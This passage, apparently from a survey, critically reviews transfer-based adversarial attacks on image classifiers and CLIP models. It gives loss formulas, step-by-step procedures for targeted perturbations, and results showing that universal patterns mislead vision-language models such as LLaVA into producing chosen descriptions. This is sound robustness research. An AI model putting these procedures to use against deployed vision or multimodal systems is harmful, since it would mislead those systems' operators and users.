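*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* also compares BIA and CDA using a label-trained transformer as the surrogate. BIA, which attacks features, fooled ResNet-50 on only 21.83% of images, while CDA, which uses a loss on class scores, fooled it on 74.32%. BIA's advantage over CDA on convolutional surrogates therefore doesn't extend to every kind of network, which limits the case for attacking features.

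The next table gives success rates across domains at ε = 10, so higher values mean stronger attacks. The last three columns again average the results for the bird, car and aircraft classifiers of each architecture. The dSVA row is for the attack with both models and no attention weights.

| Attack and surrogate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | SENet154 | SE-ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
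| BIA, VGG-19 | 39.04% | 68.25% | 71.92% | 46.99% | 39.32% |
| BIA, ResNet-152 | 26.24% | 49.36% | 53.99% | 68.08% | 33.43% |
| BIA, DenseNet-169 | 22.05% | 45.82% | 90.40% | 59.09% | 54.52% |
| dSVA, DINO and MAE | 23.64% | 50.28% | 64.36% | 79.11% | 67.08% |

dSVA was clearly the strongest on SENet154 and SE-ResNet101, but BIA with DenseNet-169 was 26 points ahead on ResNet-50. Over all nine fine-grained classifiers, dSVA averaged 70.2% and BIA with DenseNet-169 averaged 68.0%. The paper's claim of a gain of about 6% across domains therefore overstates dSVA's lead over the best BIA generator on these datasets.

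The comparison also omits BIA's attention module. Zhang and colleagues found that plain BIA with DenseNet-169 reduced these classifiers' correct answers by 68%, which matches the success rate above. With the attention module, the reduction was 77%. If the two papers measure success in the same way, the 2022 attack with attention still outperforms dSVA on average.

dSVA's own attention weights had mixed effects. They changed the average on the fine-grained classifiers by less than half a point in the default configuration. When the transformers processed overlapping patches, the weights raised it from 57.5% to 68.0%, still below the default.

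The best dSVA variants reached 12.88% on house numbers and 12.66% on STL-10, compared with 12.79% and 10.75% for BIA with DenseNet-169. The paper attributes the house-number result to DINO's sensitivity to shape, but the lead is only 0.09 percentage points, and the other three DINO variants scored between 6.54% and 9.30%. All these rates are low, and without a noise baseline it is hard to tell how much of them is due to transfer.

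### When surrogate and target share a design

BIA with VGG-19 outperformed every dSVA variant, reaching 39.04% on CIFAR-10 and 68.25% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.87% and 55.53% for the best dSVA variant. The paper calls this unsurprising because the CIFAR classifiers have a VGG-like design.

Results within ImageNet support that explanation. BIA beat dSVA whenever the surrogate and target models came from the same family. The margin was less than a point with transfer from VGG-19 to VGG-16 and from DenseNet-169 to DenseNet-121, and almost 11 points from ResNet-152 to ResNet-50.

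Sharing a design with the target gave BIA's ResNet-152 surrogate an advantage when both models had been trained on ImageNet, but not when the target had been trained on a different, fine-grained task. ResNet-152 was the best of BIA's three surrogates against an ImageNet ResNet-50, with a fooling rate of 92.52%. Against ResNet-50 classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, it was the worst, at 53.99%, while DenseNet-169 reached 90.40%.

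VGG's advantage on CIFAR may therefore have another cause. VGG-19's features might be easier to disrupt through tiny images, or the chosen layer might suit such images better. The experiments can't separate these explanations because all the CIFAR targets resemble VGG. Training a ResNet on CIFAR and attacking it with the same generators would help separate them. If the target's design explains the advantage, the ResNet-152 generator should do better relative to the VGG-19 generator than it did on the VGG-like targets.

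### Different values for the same baseline

Two results for the same attack, surrogate and dataset are not always comparable. For CDA and BIA with VGG-16, the averages in *NAT* are within a point of those of Zhang and colleagues. Results for CDA with ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10 differ much more. Zhang and colleagues found that the target lost 29% of its correct answers under this attack, while dSVA's developers report a success rate of 10.34%.

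*AIM* (Li, Ma and Jiang, 2025) describes a generator that takes a second image as input and uses it to rescale and shift its feature maps. For untargeted attacks, this guiding image comes from a wrong class, which should keep the generator from fitting the clean image and the surrogate too closely. The paper reports that, with VGG-16 and ε = 10, average accuracy was 40.34% under AIM, compared with 52.69% under BIA and 52.45% under CDA.

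AIM lowers the target models' accuracy by 42 points, from 82.76% to 40.34%, while NAT lowers it by 50 points, from 90.81% to 40.94%. Most of the difference in clean accuracy comes from the aircraft classifiers, which score 71% to 74% in the AIM experiments and about 92% in the NAT experiments. The AIM paper names a flower dataset in its description of the experiments but aircraft in its results, so it is unclear which dataset was used. CDA and BIA are also level in the AIM experiments, but 20 points apart in *NAT*.

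In AIM's ablation, much of the gain came from the guiding image. BIA's loss alone left accuracy at 50.48%, the new loss alone left it at 65.62%, and the two together left it at 40.34%. However, the formula for the new loss compares the guiding images only with the clean image, so the generator cannot change its value. Since the loss clearly affects the results, Li and colleagues probably used the altered image in their code.

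### An independent benchmark

Wang and colleagues, who did not design CDA, LTP or dSVA, tested these three and four other generator attacks under the same conditions in 2026. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and ε = 16. Averaged over eight undefended classifiers, the success rate was 89.0% for LTP, 79.2% for CDA (which they call CDTP) and 68.8% for dSVA. The order stayed the same when they included five defences. No later generator in the benchmark matched LTP on average, although dSVA was slightly stronger against one vision transformer.

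This contradicts the claim that dSVA generally outperforms CDA. dSVA fooled ResNet-50 on 68.0% of images in the benchmark, compared with 81.70% in its developers' tests, even though the benchmark allows larger perturbations. LTP did better in the benchmark, fooling the transformer Swin on 94.1% of images, compared with 17.9% in *NAT*. The higher perturbation limit probably explains part of that increase. A different surrogate may explain more, but the benchmark's table of generator attacks doesn't name the surrogates. The ranking therefore applies to the generators tested and may not hold for every version of each method.

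Generators also no longer perform best within ImageNet, although they did in the comparisons by Naseer and colleagues. OPS, which optimises each image separately while randomly varying the image and the surrogate, averaged 91.2% over all the benchmark's targets and defences, compared with 75.07% for the generator LTP.

None of these tests measures cross-domain transfer, because every target classifies ImageNet photographs. The benchmark's generator table also omits BIA, FACL-Attack, PDCL-Attack, NAT and AIM, so it provides no check on their results on birds, cars and aircraft. A ranking on ImageNet can't replace a cross-domain test. In *NAT*, LTP beat BIA by almost 7 points on convolutional ImageNet classifiers, but the two were less than a point apart on the fine-grained datasets.

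## Targeted attacks between models with different label sets

The cross-domain attacks in the previous sections were untargeted. Making a model predict a specific wrong class is harder, because if the surrogate lacks that class, the attacker can't directly optimize the image towards it. Researchers have instead used a related class from the surrogate's label set, a collection of images of the target class, or a single image of it.

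Success rates depend heavily on the target class. In one 2021 experiment, adversarial examples made with surrogates that had a lizard class but no snake class caused other models to label 56.5% of photographs "snake". Examples made with surrogates that had a boat class caused the same models to label only 2.1% "large vehicle". A 2025 generator got 19.26% of house-number images classified as the target digit, while an attack that ignored the target could have reached about 11%.

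### A direction and a chance level

BIA and similar attacks move an image's features away from their original values, and they succeed if the image crosses any decision boundary. A targeted attack has to move the image into a chosen class, usually by minimising the surrogate's cross-entropy loss for that class. A surrogate whose label set lacks the class has no output for it, so there is no gradient to follow. According to *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023), most targeted attacks avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker can train a surrogate on the target model's own data.

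Targeted attacks can also succeed by luck. Suppose the target model has K classes, and for each image the attacker picks one of the K − 1 wrong classes at random. If the model misclassifies a share e of the altered images, but its answers don't depend on the attacker's choice, the attack succeeds on

e / (K − 1)

of the images. With ten classes, that is at most 11.1%, even if the model gets every image wrong. With 1,000 classes, it is at most 0.1%.

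This limit holds however the errors are distributed. If a digit classifier classified every altered image as a 7, the attack would succeed only when the target was 7. But the limit applies to the success rate averaged over target classes. An attack that always targeted 7 would appear to succeed every time, so the success rate for a single class needs a different control.

### Borrowing a related class

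Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...*, used a "proxy" class, a class in the surrogate's label set that the target model tends to confuse with the desired class. To find proxies, they passed unaltered images from each of the surrogate's classes through the target model and recorded its predictions in a class correspondence matrix. If the target labels most lizard photographs as snakes, the entry for lizard and snake is high, and lizard becomes a candidate proxy for snake.

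Building the matrix therefore requires queries to the target, which the strict cross-domain black-box setting doesn't allow. The attacker sends only ordinary images, needs only the predicted label, and does this once, before making any adversarial examples. This may still take many queries. For their largest experiment, the team passed all 50,000 ImageNet validation images through a target model.

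An attacker might not need the matrix. Inkawhich and colleagues found that most correspondences were intuitive, such as the one between insects and spiders, and that the pattern was nearly the same across target architectures. They suggested that an attentive attacker could guess good pairs, but they didn't test attacks based on guesses.

To build two test environments, the team merged 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as "bird" and "big cat", and divided these into two sets of 15 in each environment. The team trained the surrogates, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, on one set and six target models of different designs on the other. In the first environment, both sets contained some kind of dog, cat and vehicle. In the second, the surrogates' set contained all the dogs and the targets' set contained all the cats and road vehicles, so the two sets had less in common.

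The third environment used surrogates trained on all of ImageNet and three target models trained on Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. About ten classes appear in both datasets.

### From lizard to snake

The pair of lizard and snake comes from the first environment. An attacker who wants the answer "snake" proceeds as follows:

1. Pass photographs from the surrogates' 15 classes through a target model, and find that lizards often come back as snakes.
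2. For four layers of each surrogate, train a small auxiliary model that takes the layer's features and estimates the probability that they came from a lizard.
3. Take a photograph that the target classifies correctly, such as a monkey.
4. Change its pixels in ten steps of up to 2 each, within a budget of ε = 16, so that the auxiliary models' lizard probabilities rise.
5. Submit the result to the target model and count a success only if it answers "snake".

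The fourth step maximises the average over the chosen layers of

p( lizard | f_ℓ(x + δ) ) + η · ‖f_ℓ(x + δ) − f_ℓ(x)‖ / ‖f_ℓ(x)‖.

The first term moves the features towards those of lizards, and the second moves them away from those of the original image. The second term's weight, η, is 0.000001 for ResNet-50 and 0.00001 for DenseNet-121, so it can have much influence only where the first term is almost flat.

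Under this feature attack, the six target models together misclassified 69.8% of photographs and labeled 56.5% of all photographs "snake". If the errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes, the models would have labeled only about 5% of photographs "snake".

The attack made the model classify 84% of monkey photographs as snakes, but only 32% of clothing photographs. The choice of method mattered even more than the starting image. As with BIA and CDA, attacking features worked much better than attacking class scores. A momentum attack on the surrogates' class scores, aimed at the same lizard class, caused errors on 31.6% of photographs and made the model classify 12.3% as snakes.

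An attacker who can send more queries can use the transferred perturbation as a starting point. With 1,000 queries per image, a query-based attack reached 86% on this pair when it started from the feature attack's perturbation and 41% when it started without it.

### Success and conceptual overlap

The table shows some of the pairs tested with the feature attack. The last column gives the success rate expected if the model's errors were spread evenly over all wrong classes.

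| Environment | Desired class | Proxy class | Any error | Desired answer | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% | 5.4% |
| First | Big cat | House cat | 74.1% | 54.1% | 5.3% |
| First | Beetle | Insect | 68.0% | 32.0% | 4.9% |
| First | Crab | Turtle | 62.3% | 25.1% | 4.5% |
| First | Crab | Fish | 61.3% | 25.0% | 4.4% |
| First | Beetle | Spider | 45.9% | 5.7% | 3.3% |
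| First | Large vehicle | Boat | 59.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Second | Large vehicle | Train | 60.8% | 44.8% | 4.3% |
| Second | Spider | Insect | 55.7% | 44.4% | 4.0% |
| Second | House cat | Spaniel | 59.7% | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Second | Fungus | Fruit | 51.7% | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| Places365 | Shoe shop | Shoe shop | 94.8% | 80.8% | 0.3% |
| Places365 | Campsite | Mountain tent | 88.9% | 59.5% | 0.2% |
| Places365 | Hot spring | Geyser | 83.7% | 6.6% | 0.2% |

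The success rate fell as the two label sets became less similar. It averaged 32.5% over the 11 pairs in the first environment and 21.1% over the 10 pairs in the second. On Places365, it averaged 43.7% for the eight classes that also exist in ImageNet and 26.4% for the twelve that don't. A good proxy can still work better than a shared class. "Mountain tent", used as a proxy for "campsite", had a higher success rate than five of the eight shared classes. Photographs of campsites usually contain tents, so the Places365 models had probably learned to associate tents with campsites.

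The best evidence that the attack steers the target comes from comparing pairs that have the same desired class but different proxies. With small vehicles as the proxy, the target models answered "large vehicle" on 65.3% of photographs. With boats, they did so on 2.1%, which is less than an even spread of errors would give. The target models, photographs and budget were the same, so a general tendency to answer "large vehicle" can't explain the first figure. The results for crab are less convincing because fish and turtles gave almost identical rates, as would happen if the target models tended to label disturbed images as crabs whatever the proxy.

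Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a strong entry in the correspondence matrix is necessary but not sufficient for a targeted attack to succeed. The table supports the claim that it is not sufficient, because attacks on pairs with strong entries sometimes failed. They did not attack pairs with weak entries, so the claim that a strong entry is necessary remains a conjecture.

They also compare their best rates with targeted success of about 50% between ordinary ImageNet models. That comparison makes the new results look better than they are, because a model with 15 broad classes has far fewer possible wrong answers than one with 1,000. In the first two environments, all the photographs come from ImageNet, so those tests use different label sets but provide little evidence about transfer between different kinds of image.

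### Matching a collection of target images

*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, the 2021 paper by Naseer and colleagues, replaces the label with example images. Its method, TTP, trains one generator per target class. In each training step, the surrogate processes a batch of altered images and a batch of images of, say, fire engines. The generator learns to make the surrogate's softmax outputs for the two batches alike by minimising

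KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ).

Here p is the surrogate's softmax output for an altered image, and q is its output for an image of a fire engine. Suppose the surrogate has three outputs, q is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), and p starts at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The loss is 2.34. If the generator moves p to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the loss drops to 0.08. The formula compares one altered image with one target image at a time, but the pairs are random, so the generator has to learn what fire engines have in common.

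TTP also applies this loss to rotated, cropped and recoloured copies of the training images, so that the pattern survives such changes. A third loss term compares how similar images within each batch are to one another.

None of these losses involves a class, so the surrogate doesn't have to output class scores. Naseer and colleagues trained generators on the features of MoCo, a network trained on unlabelled images, and these generators still outperformed CDA with a label-trained surrogate. But the attacker does need a set of fire engine images, which someone has to pick out. The experiments used 1,300 images per target class from the ImageNet training set, on which the target models had also been trained.

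In one test, the generator learned to alter paintings instead of photographs. The table gives the share of ImageNet validation images that received the desired label at ε = 16, averaged over ten target classes.

| Surrogate | Target model | CDA | TTP, paintings | TTP, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | 16.26% | 45.53% | 45.77% |
| VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | 5.73% | 26.72% | 27.18% |
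| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 54.28% | 71.35% | 68.72% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 64.58% | 73.09% | 78.15% |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 73.57% | 84.76% | 81.64% |

Generators trained on paintings did about as well as those trained on photographs, and sometimes better. This is only loosely cross-domain, because the surrogate and target models were trained on ImageNet and the fire engine images also come from it. The result does agree with the earlier evidence that a generator's training images matter little.

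A different test changed the target's training data while keeping its classes. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TTP produced the desired label on 78.8% of images when the target was an ordinary VGG-16. The rate fell to 30.3% when the VGG-16 had been trained on stylised images, in which an artistic style replaces the natural textures. The rate for the goose label fell only from 84.1% to 69.6%, but the rate for great grey owl fell from 56.7% to 1.3%. The owl pattern may have consisted mostly of feather texture, which is of little use for classifying stylised images.

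### One image in place of a label

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, argue that earlier "cross-domain" targeted attacks, including TTP, rely on a surrogate trained on the target model's dataset. Their attack, CD-MTA, takes the image to be altered and a second image that shows the desired class, so a single generator can target any class for which the attacker has a picture.

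The generator first converts both images into feature maps. It normalises the maps of the first image, then rescales and shifts them at each position by amounts computed from the second. The result becomes a perturbation within the budget of 16. During training, the main loss is

1 − cos( f_L(x′), f_L(x_t) ),

where x_t is the target image and f_L is a middle layer of the surrogate. BIA lowers the cosine between the altered image and the original, while CD-MTA raises the cosine between the altered image and the target image.

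Suppose the original image has the features (3, 4, 0) and the target image has (0, 3, 4). An altered image with the features (0, 0, 5) would be ideal for BIA, because its cosine with the original is 0. Its cosine with the target is 0.8, so the features (0, 3, 4) would be better for CD-MTA, even though they are closer to the original. A second, lighter loss makes the same comparison using the generator's feature maps.

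Gonçalves and colleagues trained the generator on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it produced the target class on 56.90% of images against ResNet-152 and 34.64% against DenseNet-121, but only 8.87% against a vision transformer. The rate expected by chance is at most 0.1%. GAKer, an earlier attack that also uses a target image, reached 23.05%, 23.80% and 1.44% against these models, respectively.

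These classes were new only to the generator. The surrogate had learned all 1,000, so its middle layers had features suited to the 800 "unseen" ones. Gonçalves and colleagues criticise GAKer for a similar advantage, since it passes the target image through such a classifier to make each adversarial example. CD-MTA uses the classifier only during training, but still learns from its features.

They also tested whether each generator was biased toward its training classes. They aimed 40,000 altered images at unseen classes and measured the share of wrong answers that fell in the 200 training classes. The share was about 30% for both GAKer and CGNC, which describes the desired class to its generator through CLIP's text vectors. It was about 20% for random noise, as expected if all classes were equally likely, and close to that for CD-MTA.

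### House numbers and the chance level

The cross-domain test used the same seven datasets as BIA. The table shows how often each attack produced the desired class with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The figures for birds, cars and aircraft are averages over three target models. The third column gives 1/(K − 1), the highest rate possible if the target model's predictions don't depend on which class the attacker chose.

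| Target dataset | Classes | Limit by luck | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 11.1% | 9.87% | 2.00% | 19.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11.1% | 9.86% | 3.60% | 11.76% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 11.1% | 10.24% | 3.90% | 6.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.00% | 0.82% | 4.02% |
| Birds | 200 | 0.5% | 0.54% | 0.98% | 9.37% |
| Cars | 196 | 0.5% | 0.57% | 0.31% | 12.12% |
| Aircraft | 100 | 1.0% | 1.76% | 0.87% | 14.98% |

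CD-MTA's 19.26% on house numbers is the highest figure in the table, but it is less than twice the limit. It is still unlikely to be luck, because it is 8 points above the limit and the sampling error would be only a little over 1 point even with just 1,000 test images. The choice of target image therefore does affect the SVHN model's output on at least some house numbers, although the attack fails on about four in five.

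The results for birds, cars and aircraft are much stronger evidence. CD-MTA's rate for cars is more than 20 times the limit, although it looks lower than the SVHN rate. On CIFAR-10, CD-MTA's rate barely exceeds the limit, and with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate it is 8.95%, which is below the limit. The STL-10 result could come entirely from untargeted errors. If the model misclassified 60% of the images at random, 6.7% would receive the target label. Gonçalves and colleagues don't report error rates on these datasets, so a lower chance level can't be calculated.

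The CD-MTA paper claims a gain of up to 17.26 points across domains. This is the gap between CD-MTA and GAKer on SVHN, where GAKer scores 2.00%, well below the limit. The gap between CD-MTA and CGNC is 9.39 points.

CGNC's figures look odd because most are very close to one divided by the number of classes, and they hardly change with the surrogate. If CGNC never steers the model toward the desired class, its rate of 9.87% on SVHN means that it causes errors on about 89% of house numbers, which would make it far more destructive than BIA. A simpler explanation is that its test included images that already belonged to the desired class. An attack that changed nothing would then score about 10% on any dataset with ten equally common classes. This would contradict Gonçalves and colleagues' statement that the two images always came from different classes. If CD-MTA's results were counted the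 same way, chance could explain a rate of about 10% on SVHN instead of about 11%, so its 19.26% would still be above chance.

It is less clear what the SVHN model responds to. The attacker supplies a picture of the desired digit, and the generator could copy a faint outline of it onto the house number, in which case the model would be classifying a faint but real digit. When the team removed the surrogate's loss and kept only the lighter one, the success rate fell from 19.26% to 6.89%, so the surrogate's features do help create an effective pattern. A direct control would blend the target image into the house number within the same budget, without a surrogate.

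The target image also gives the attacker a sample from the target domain, which BIA's attacker lacks. The image comes from the target dataset's evaluation set, so the target model was not trained on it. Gonçalves and colleagues defend giving the attacker this image with the example of face recognition, where someone who wants to impersonate a particular person will usually have a photograph of them.

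### What a chosen wrong answer reveals

A perturbation can cause errors in the target model without steering it toward the intended class. On Places365, Inkawhich and colleagues used baseball players as a proxy for "baseball field". Their attack on class scores caused errors on 54.2% of photographs but produced "baseball field" on only 0.1%, about what would result if the errors were spread evenly over the 364 wrong classes. The perturbation transferred well by error rate, but it seems to have carried no information about baseball to the target model. The feature attack on the same pair raised the rate of "baseball field" to 22.0%.

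Targeted success above chance requires more than a fragile target. The target has to respond to the pattern in a way that matches the attacker's choice, so the two networks must share some features. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* also suggests this. Its generators built on ResNet-152 transferred better to ResNet-50 than to ResNet-18. If fragility determined the outcome, ResNet-18 should have been the easier target because it is the weaker classifier.

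An attack can transfer between networks that detect the same features, such as scales, but encode them differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared perturbations added to the image with perturbations added directly to a network's activations, and counted an attack as a success only if the network predicted the chosen class. The image perturbations transferred between image classifiers, while the activation perturbations mostly didn't, apart from some success at the first layer.

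Targeted success also doesn't show that the shared feature is a flaw. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes targeted noise as implanting features of the desired class in the image, and TTP's patterns can look like such features before clipping. A generator trained to target "snowmobile" produced patterns resembling the machine's blades when DenseNet-121 was the surrogate, and pine trees with DenseNet-169. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that shared textures, such as the scales of lizards and snakes, help explain why one class can stand in for the other. A model that recognises snakes by their scales will respond to a pattern of scales from any surrogate that learned them too, whether from snakes or lizards.

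## Universal perturbations computed on CLIP

If a surrogate classifier lacks the class an attacker wants to target, the attacker must use a related class or find an image of the target. With CLIP, the attacker can describe the target in words, because CLIP can compare an image with any phrase. CLIP was also trained on a far wider range of images than an ImageNet classifier, which makes it an attractive surrogate but makes claims of cross-domain transfer harder to judge.

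Two attacks from 2025 compute universal perturbations on CLIP models. At ε = 12, X-Transfer removed an average of 75.6% of the accuracy of nine other CLIP models on eight datasets. UnivIntruder made separately trained ImageNet classifiers label 67% of photographs "hen" at ε = 32, and about 30% at ε = 16. UnivIntruder is much better evidence of transfer between models with different training data, although its attacker knows the target's list of classes.

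### How CLIP classifies images by name

CLIP learns its shared space for images and text by training an image encoder and a text encoder together. In each training step, the model takes a batch of captioned web images and computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption. The loss for image i is

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ),

where sᵢₖ is the similarity between image i and caption k, and τ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. The loss falls as the image moves closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A matching term does the same for each caption and the images.

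To classify an image with CLIP, the user writes a phrase for each class and picks the class whose phrase is most similar to the image. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with "a photo of a ship", 0.25 with "a photo of a truck" and 0.20 with "a photo of a cat". The predicted class is "ship". If a perturbation changes the similarities to 0.21, 0.24 and 0.20, the predicted class becomes "truck". The user can replace these classes with 1,000 others by typing a new list, without further training.

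Since OpenAI released CLIP, other groups have trained dozens of similar models on public collections of captioned web images such as LAION.

### X-Transfer and its pool of surrogates

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for one pattern δ that disturbs as many CLIP models as possible. Their objective minimises the average of

cos( f(x + δ), f(x) )

over ImageNet photographs x, where f is a surrogate's image encoder. This is BIA's loss applied to the encoder's final output, with a fixed pattern instead of a generator. Each step moves every pixel value of δ by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the loss, then trims δ to the budget of 12.

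The attack draws its surrogates from a pool of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP models. Using the whole pool at every step would be slow, so it uses only a quarter of the models at a time. It picks those with the highest values of

Rᵢ + √( 2 ln n / nᵢ ),

where Rᵢ is a running average of the loss on model i, nᵢ is the number of times the attack has picked that model, and n is the total number of picks. The first term favours models that the pattern does not yet fool, and the second favours models that the attack has rarely tried.

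Suppose the attack has made 100 picks. Model A has an average loss of 0.9 after 40 picks, so its value is 0.9 + 0.48 = 1.38. Model B has an average loss of 0.5 after only 10 picks, so its value is 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46, and the attack picks B first. If the average losses stayed the same, A would have the higher value after 10 more picks of B.

The comparison by Huang and colleagues suggests that the size of the surrogate pool matters much more than this reward, although they credit the reward for most of the attack's success. With a single surrogate, the average success rate was 48.4%. Picking at random from the pool of 16 raised it to 66.9%, and the selection rule added only another 2.3 points. With 64 models in the pool, the rate reached 75.6%.

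### Results on other CLIP models

The success rate here is the share of the model's clean accuracy that the attack removes. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the rate is 75%. The table shows averages over nine target models, none of which is in the pool. C-PGC, an earlier attack on CLIP, uses one CLIP surrogate. Meta-UAP computes its pattern on three ImageNet classifiers.

| Dataset | Meta-UAP | C-PGC | X-Transfer, 1 surrogate | X-Transfer, pool of 16 | X-Transfer, pool of 64 |
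|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 63.7% | 72.7% | 86.6% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.4% | 82.9% | 88.3% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Traffic signs | 73.5% | 70.2% | 72.3% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Food | 46.0% | 51.3% | 49.9% | 74.8% | 80.1% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 28.4% | 37.9% | 27.6% | 50.7% | 65.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 28.5% | 38.1% | 26.3% | 52.1% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 30.9% | 40.4% | 31.2% | 56.0% | 63.4% |
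| STL-10 | 25.9% | 28.2% | 19.2% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| Average | 50.8% | 51.6% | 48.4% | 69.2% | 75.6% |

The CIFAR-10 result is about as high as this measure allows if the model gives every image the same label. Such a model still gets 10% of the images right, so if its clean accuracy were 90%, it would lose 89% of that accuracy. One of OpenAI's models came close to this, labeling 87.6% of the altered CIFAR-10 images "ship" and 99.2% of the altered CIFAR-100 images "ray".

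CIFAR and traffic-sign images are small, which may explain why every attack in the table did so well on them. The perturbation is 224 pixels wide, so a CIFAR image presumably has to be enlarged sevenfold before the perturbation is added. The enlarged image has much less fine detail than the perturbation. Averages over the eight datasets therefore make the attacks look stronger than they are on larger photographs.

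The table has no noise baseline, but AdvCLIP, an earlier universal perturbation, lowered accuracy by only about 3% on average, so a perturbation that fails to transfer may do little harm. However, Huang and colleagues took the earlier perturbations from their developers' code, and some may have had a different budget.

Meta-UAP's average is within a point of C-PGC's, so three ImageNet classifiers were about as useful for attacking CLIP models as one CLIP model. This is the paper's best evidence of transfer between models with different training data, although it comes from a baseline. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) also found that ImageNet classifiers help in attacking a CLIP model, but its attack queries the target model.

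### Four kinds of transfer

Huang and colleagues claim "super transferability", meaning that one perturbation achieves all of the following:

- **Cross-data:** it works on different images.
- **Cross-model:** it works on models other than the surrogates.
- **Cross-domain:** it works on images from several datasets.
- **Cross-task:** it works when the target does something other than the task used to build the attack.

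These perturbations transfer across domains only in the weaker sense that one fixed pattern is applied to several datasets. The surrogates and targets also had similar training data. Four of the nine targets were trained on collections also used for models in the largest surrogate pool. That pool includes a larger version of one of these targets, an EVA-CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. The other five targets are OpenAI's models. No model in the pool was trained on OpenAI's collection, but it also consists of captioned web images.

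*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) also measures transfer between datasets, using adversarial patches on infrared images. Transfer was strong for OpenAI's CLIP, but for other models it depended more on the dataset. Infrared images are further from ordinary photographs than most of X-Transfer's test sets, but a patch isn't limited by ε, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

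To test transfer across tasks, Huang and colleagues used four models that answer in sentences. The table shows how much the attack lowered each model's score on captioning MS COCO photographs and on answering questions about images from the OK-VQA dataset. It compares X-Transfer's pool of 64 with the best earlier attack in each case.

| Target model | Image encoder | Captions, earlier | Captions, X-Transfer | Questions, earlier | Questions, X-Transfer |
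|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI CLIP | 22.9% | 53.3% | 13.4% | 28.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI CLIP | 17.2% | 29.6% | 11.7% | 31.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | 12.1% | 28.6% | 6.3% | 17.6% |
| BLIP2 | EVA-CLIP | 13.0% | 64.1% | 17.2% | 53.7% |

All four models process images with a CLIP-type encoder, so the perturbation attacks the same type of component it was computed on, except that the output now goes to a language model. The language model still affects the result: OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same encoder, but LLaVA's captions lost only about half as large a share of their score. X-Transfer failed in one case, on VizWiz, a set of questions asked by blind people. It removed 4.0% of MiniGPT-4's score there, less than an older pattern computed on an ImageNet classifier.

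The attack can also aim for a chosen description by raising the similarity between the altered image and that text. When a night-time cityscape carried a pattern made for the description of a great white shark flying over a bridge, LLaVA described the image as a shark flying over a city. The pool of 64 made the chosen description the top answer on 57.2% of ImageNet photographs, averaged over ten descriptions and the nine CLIP targets.

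### What the patterns look like

X-Transfer's untargeted patterns often resemble buildings mixed with garbled text, but CLIP doesn't seem to recognize buildings in them. Its most common prediction was "cheese factory" on the scene dataset and "cheese plate" on the food dataset.

The surrogates influence these patterns much more than the images used in the optimisation do. Replacing ImageNet with MS COCO photographs lowered the average success rate only from 69.2% to 65.4%. When the surrogates were CLIP models fine-tuned on aerial images, the pattern looked like an aerial image, even when the attack was computed on ImageNet photographs. This agrees with a 2020 finding that a universal perturbation carries strong features while the photographs behave like noise. If those features come from the surrogates' training data, a surrogate trained on much of the web can supply more of them than one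 trained only on ImageNet.

### Text in place of the target's classes

In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a single CLIP model to attack classifiers unconnected to CLIP. Their attack, UnivIntruder, computes one pattern for each target class. It requires only the name of the class, whereas CD-MTA requires a picture of it.

Suppose the target sorts images into ships, cats and dogs, and the attacker wants it to answer "ship". The attacker has a labeled public photograph of a teapot and proceeds as follows:

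1. Add the pattern to the photograph, then randomly rotate, shift, rescale or flip the result and blank out three rectangles.
2. Subtract CLIP's vector for the clean photograph from its vector for the altered one. The difference is the direction in which the pattern moved the image.
3. Subtract the text vector for "teapot" from the text vectors for "ship", "cat" and "dog", which gives three directions to compare with it.
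4. Compute the cosine between the image direction and each text direction, and treat the three cosines as class scores.
5. Change the pattern to lower the cross-entropy loss for "ship".

If the cosines are 0.5 for ship, 0.1 for cat and 0 for dog, the softmax gives "ship" a probability of 0.44. The attack can raise this probability by moving the image towards ships or away from cats and dogs. Xu and colleagues use differences between vectors so that peculiarities of the public photographs, such as a blue tint, largely cancel out.

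The method therefore assumes that the attacker knows the target's full list of classes, which the strict cross-domain black-box setting rules out. It also assumes that the attacker knows the image size the target uses. But it doesn't require queries to the target, any of the target's training data, or a surrogate trained on that data.

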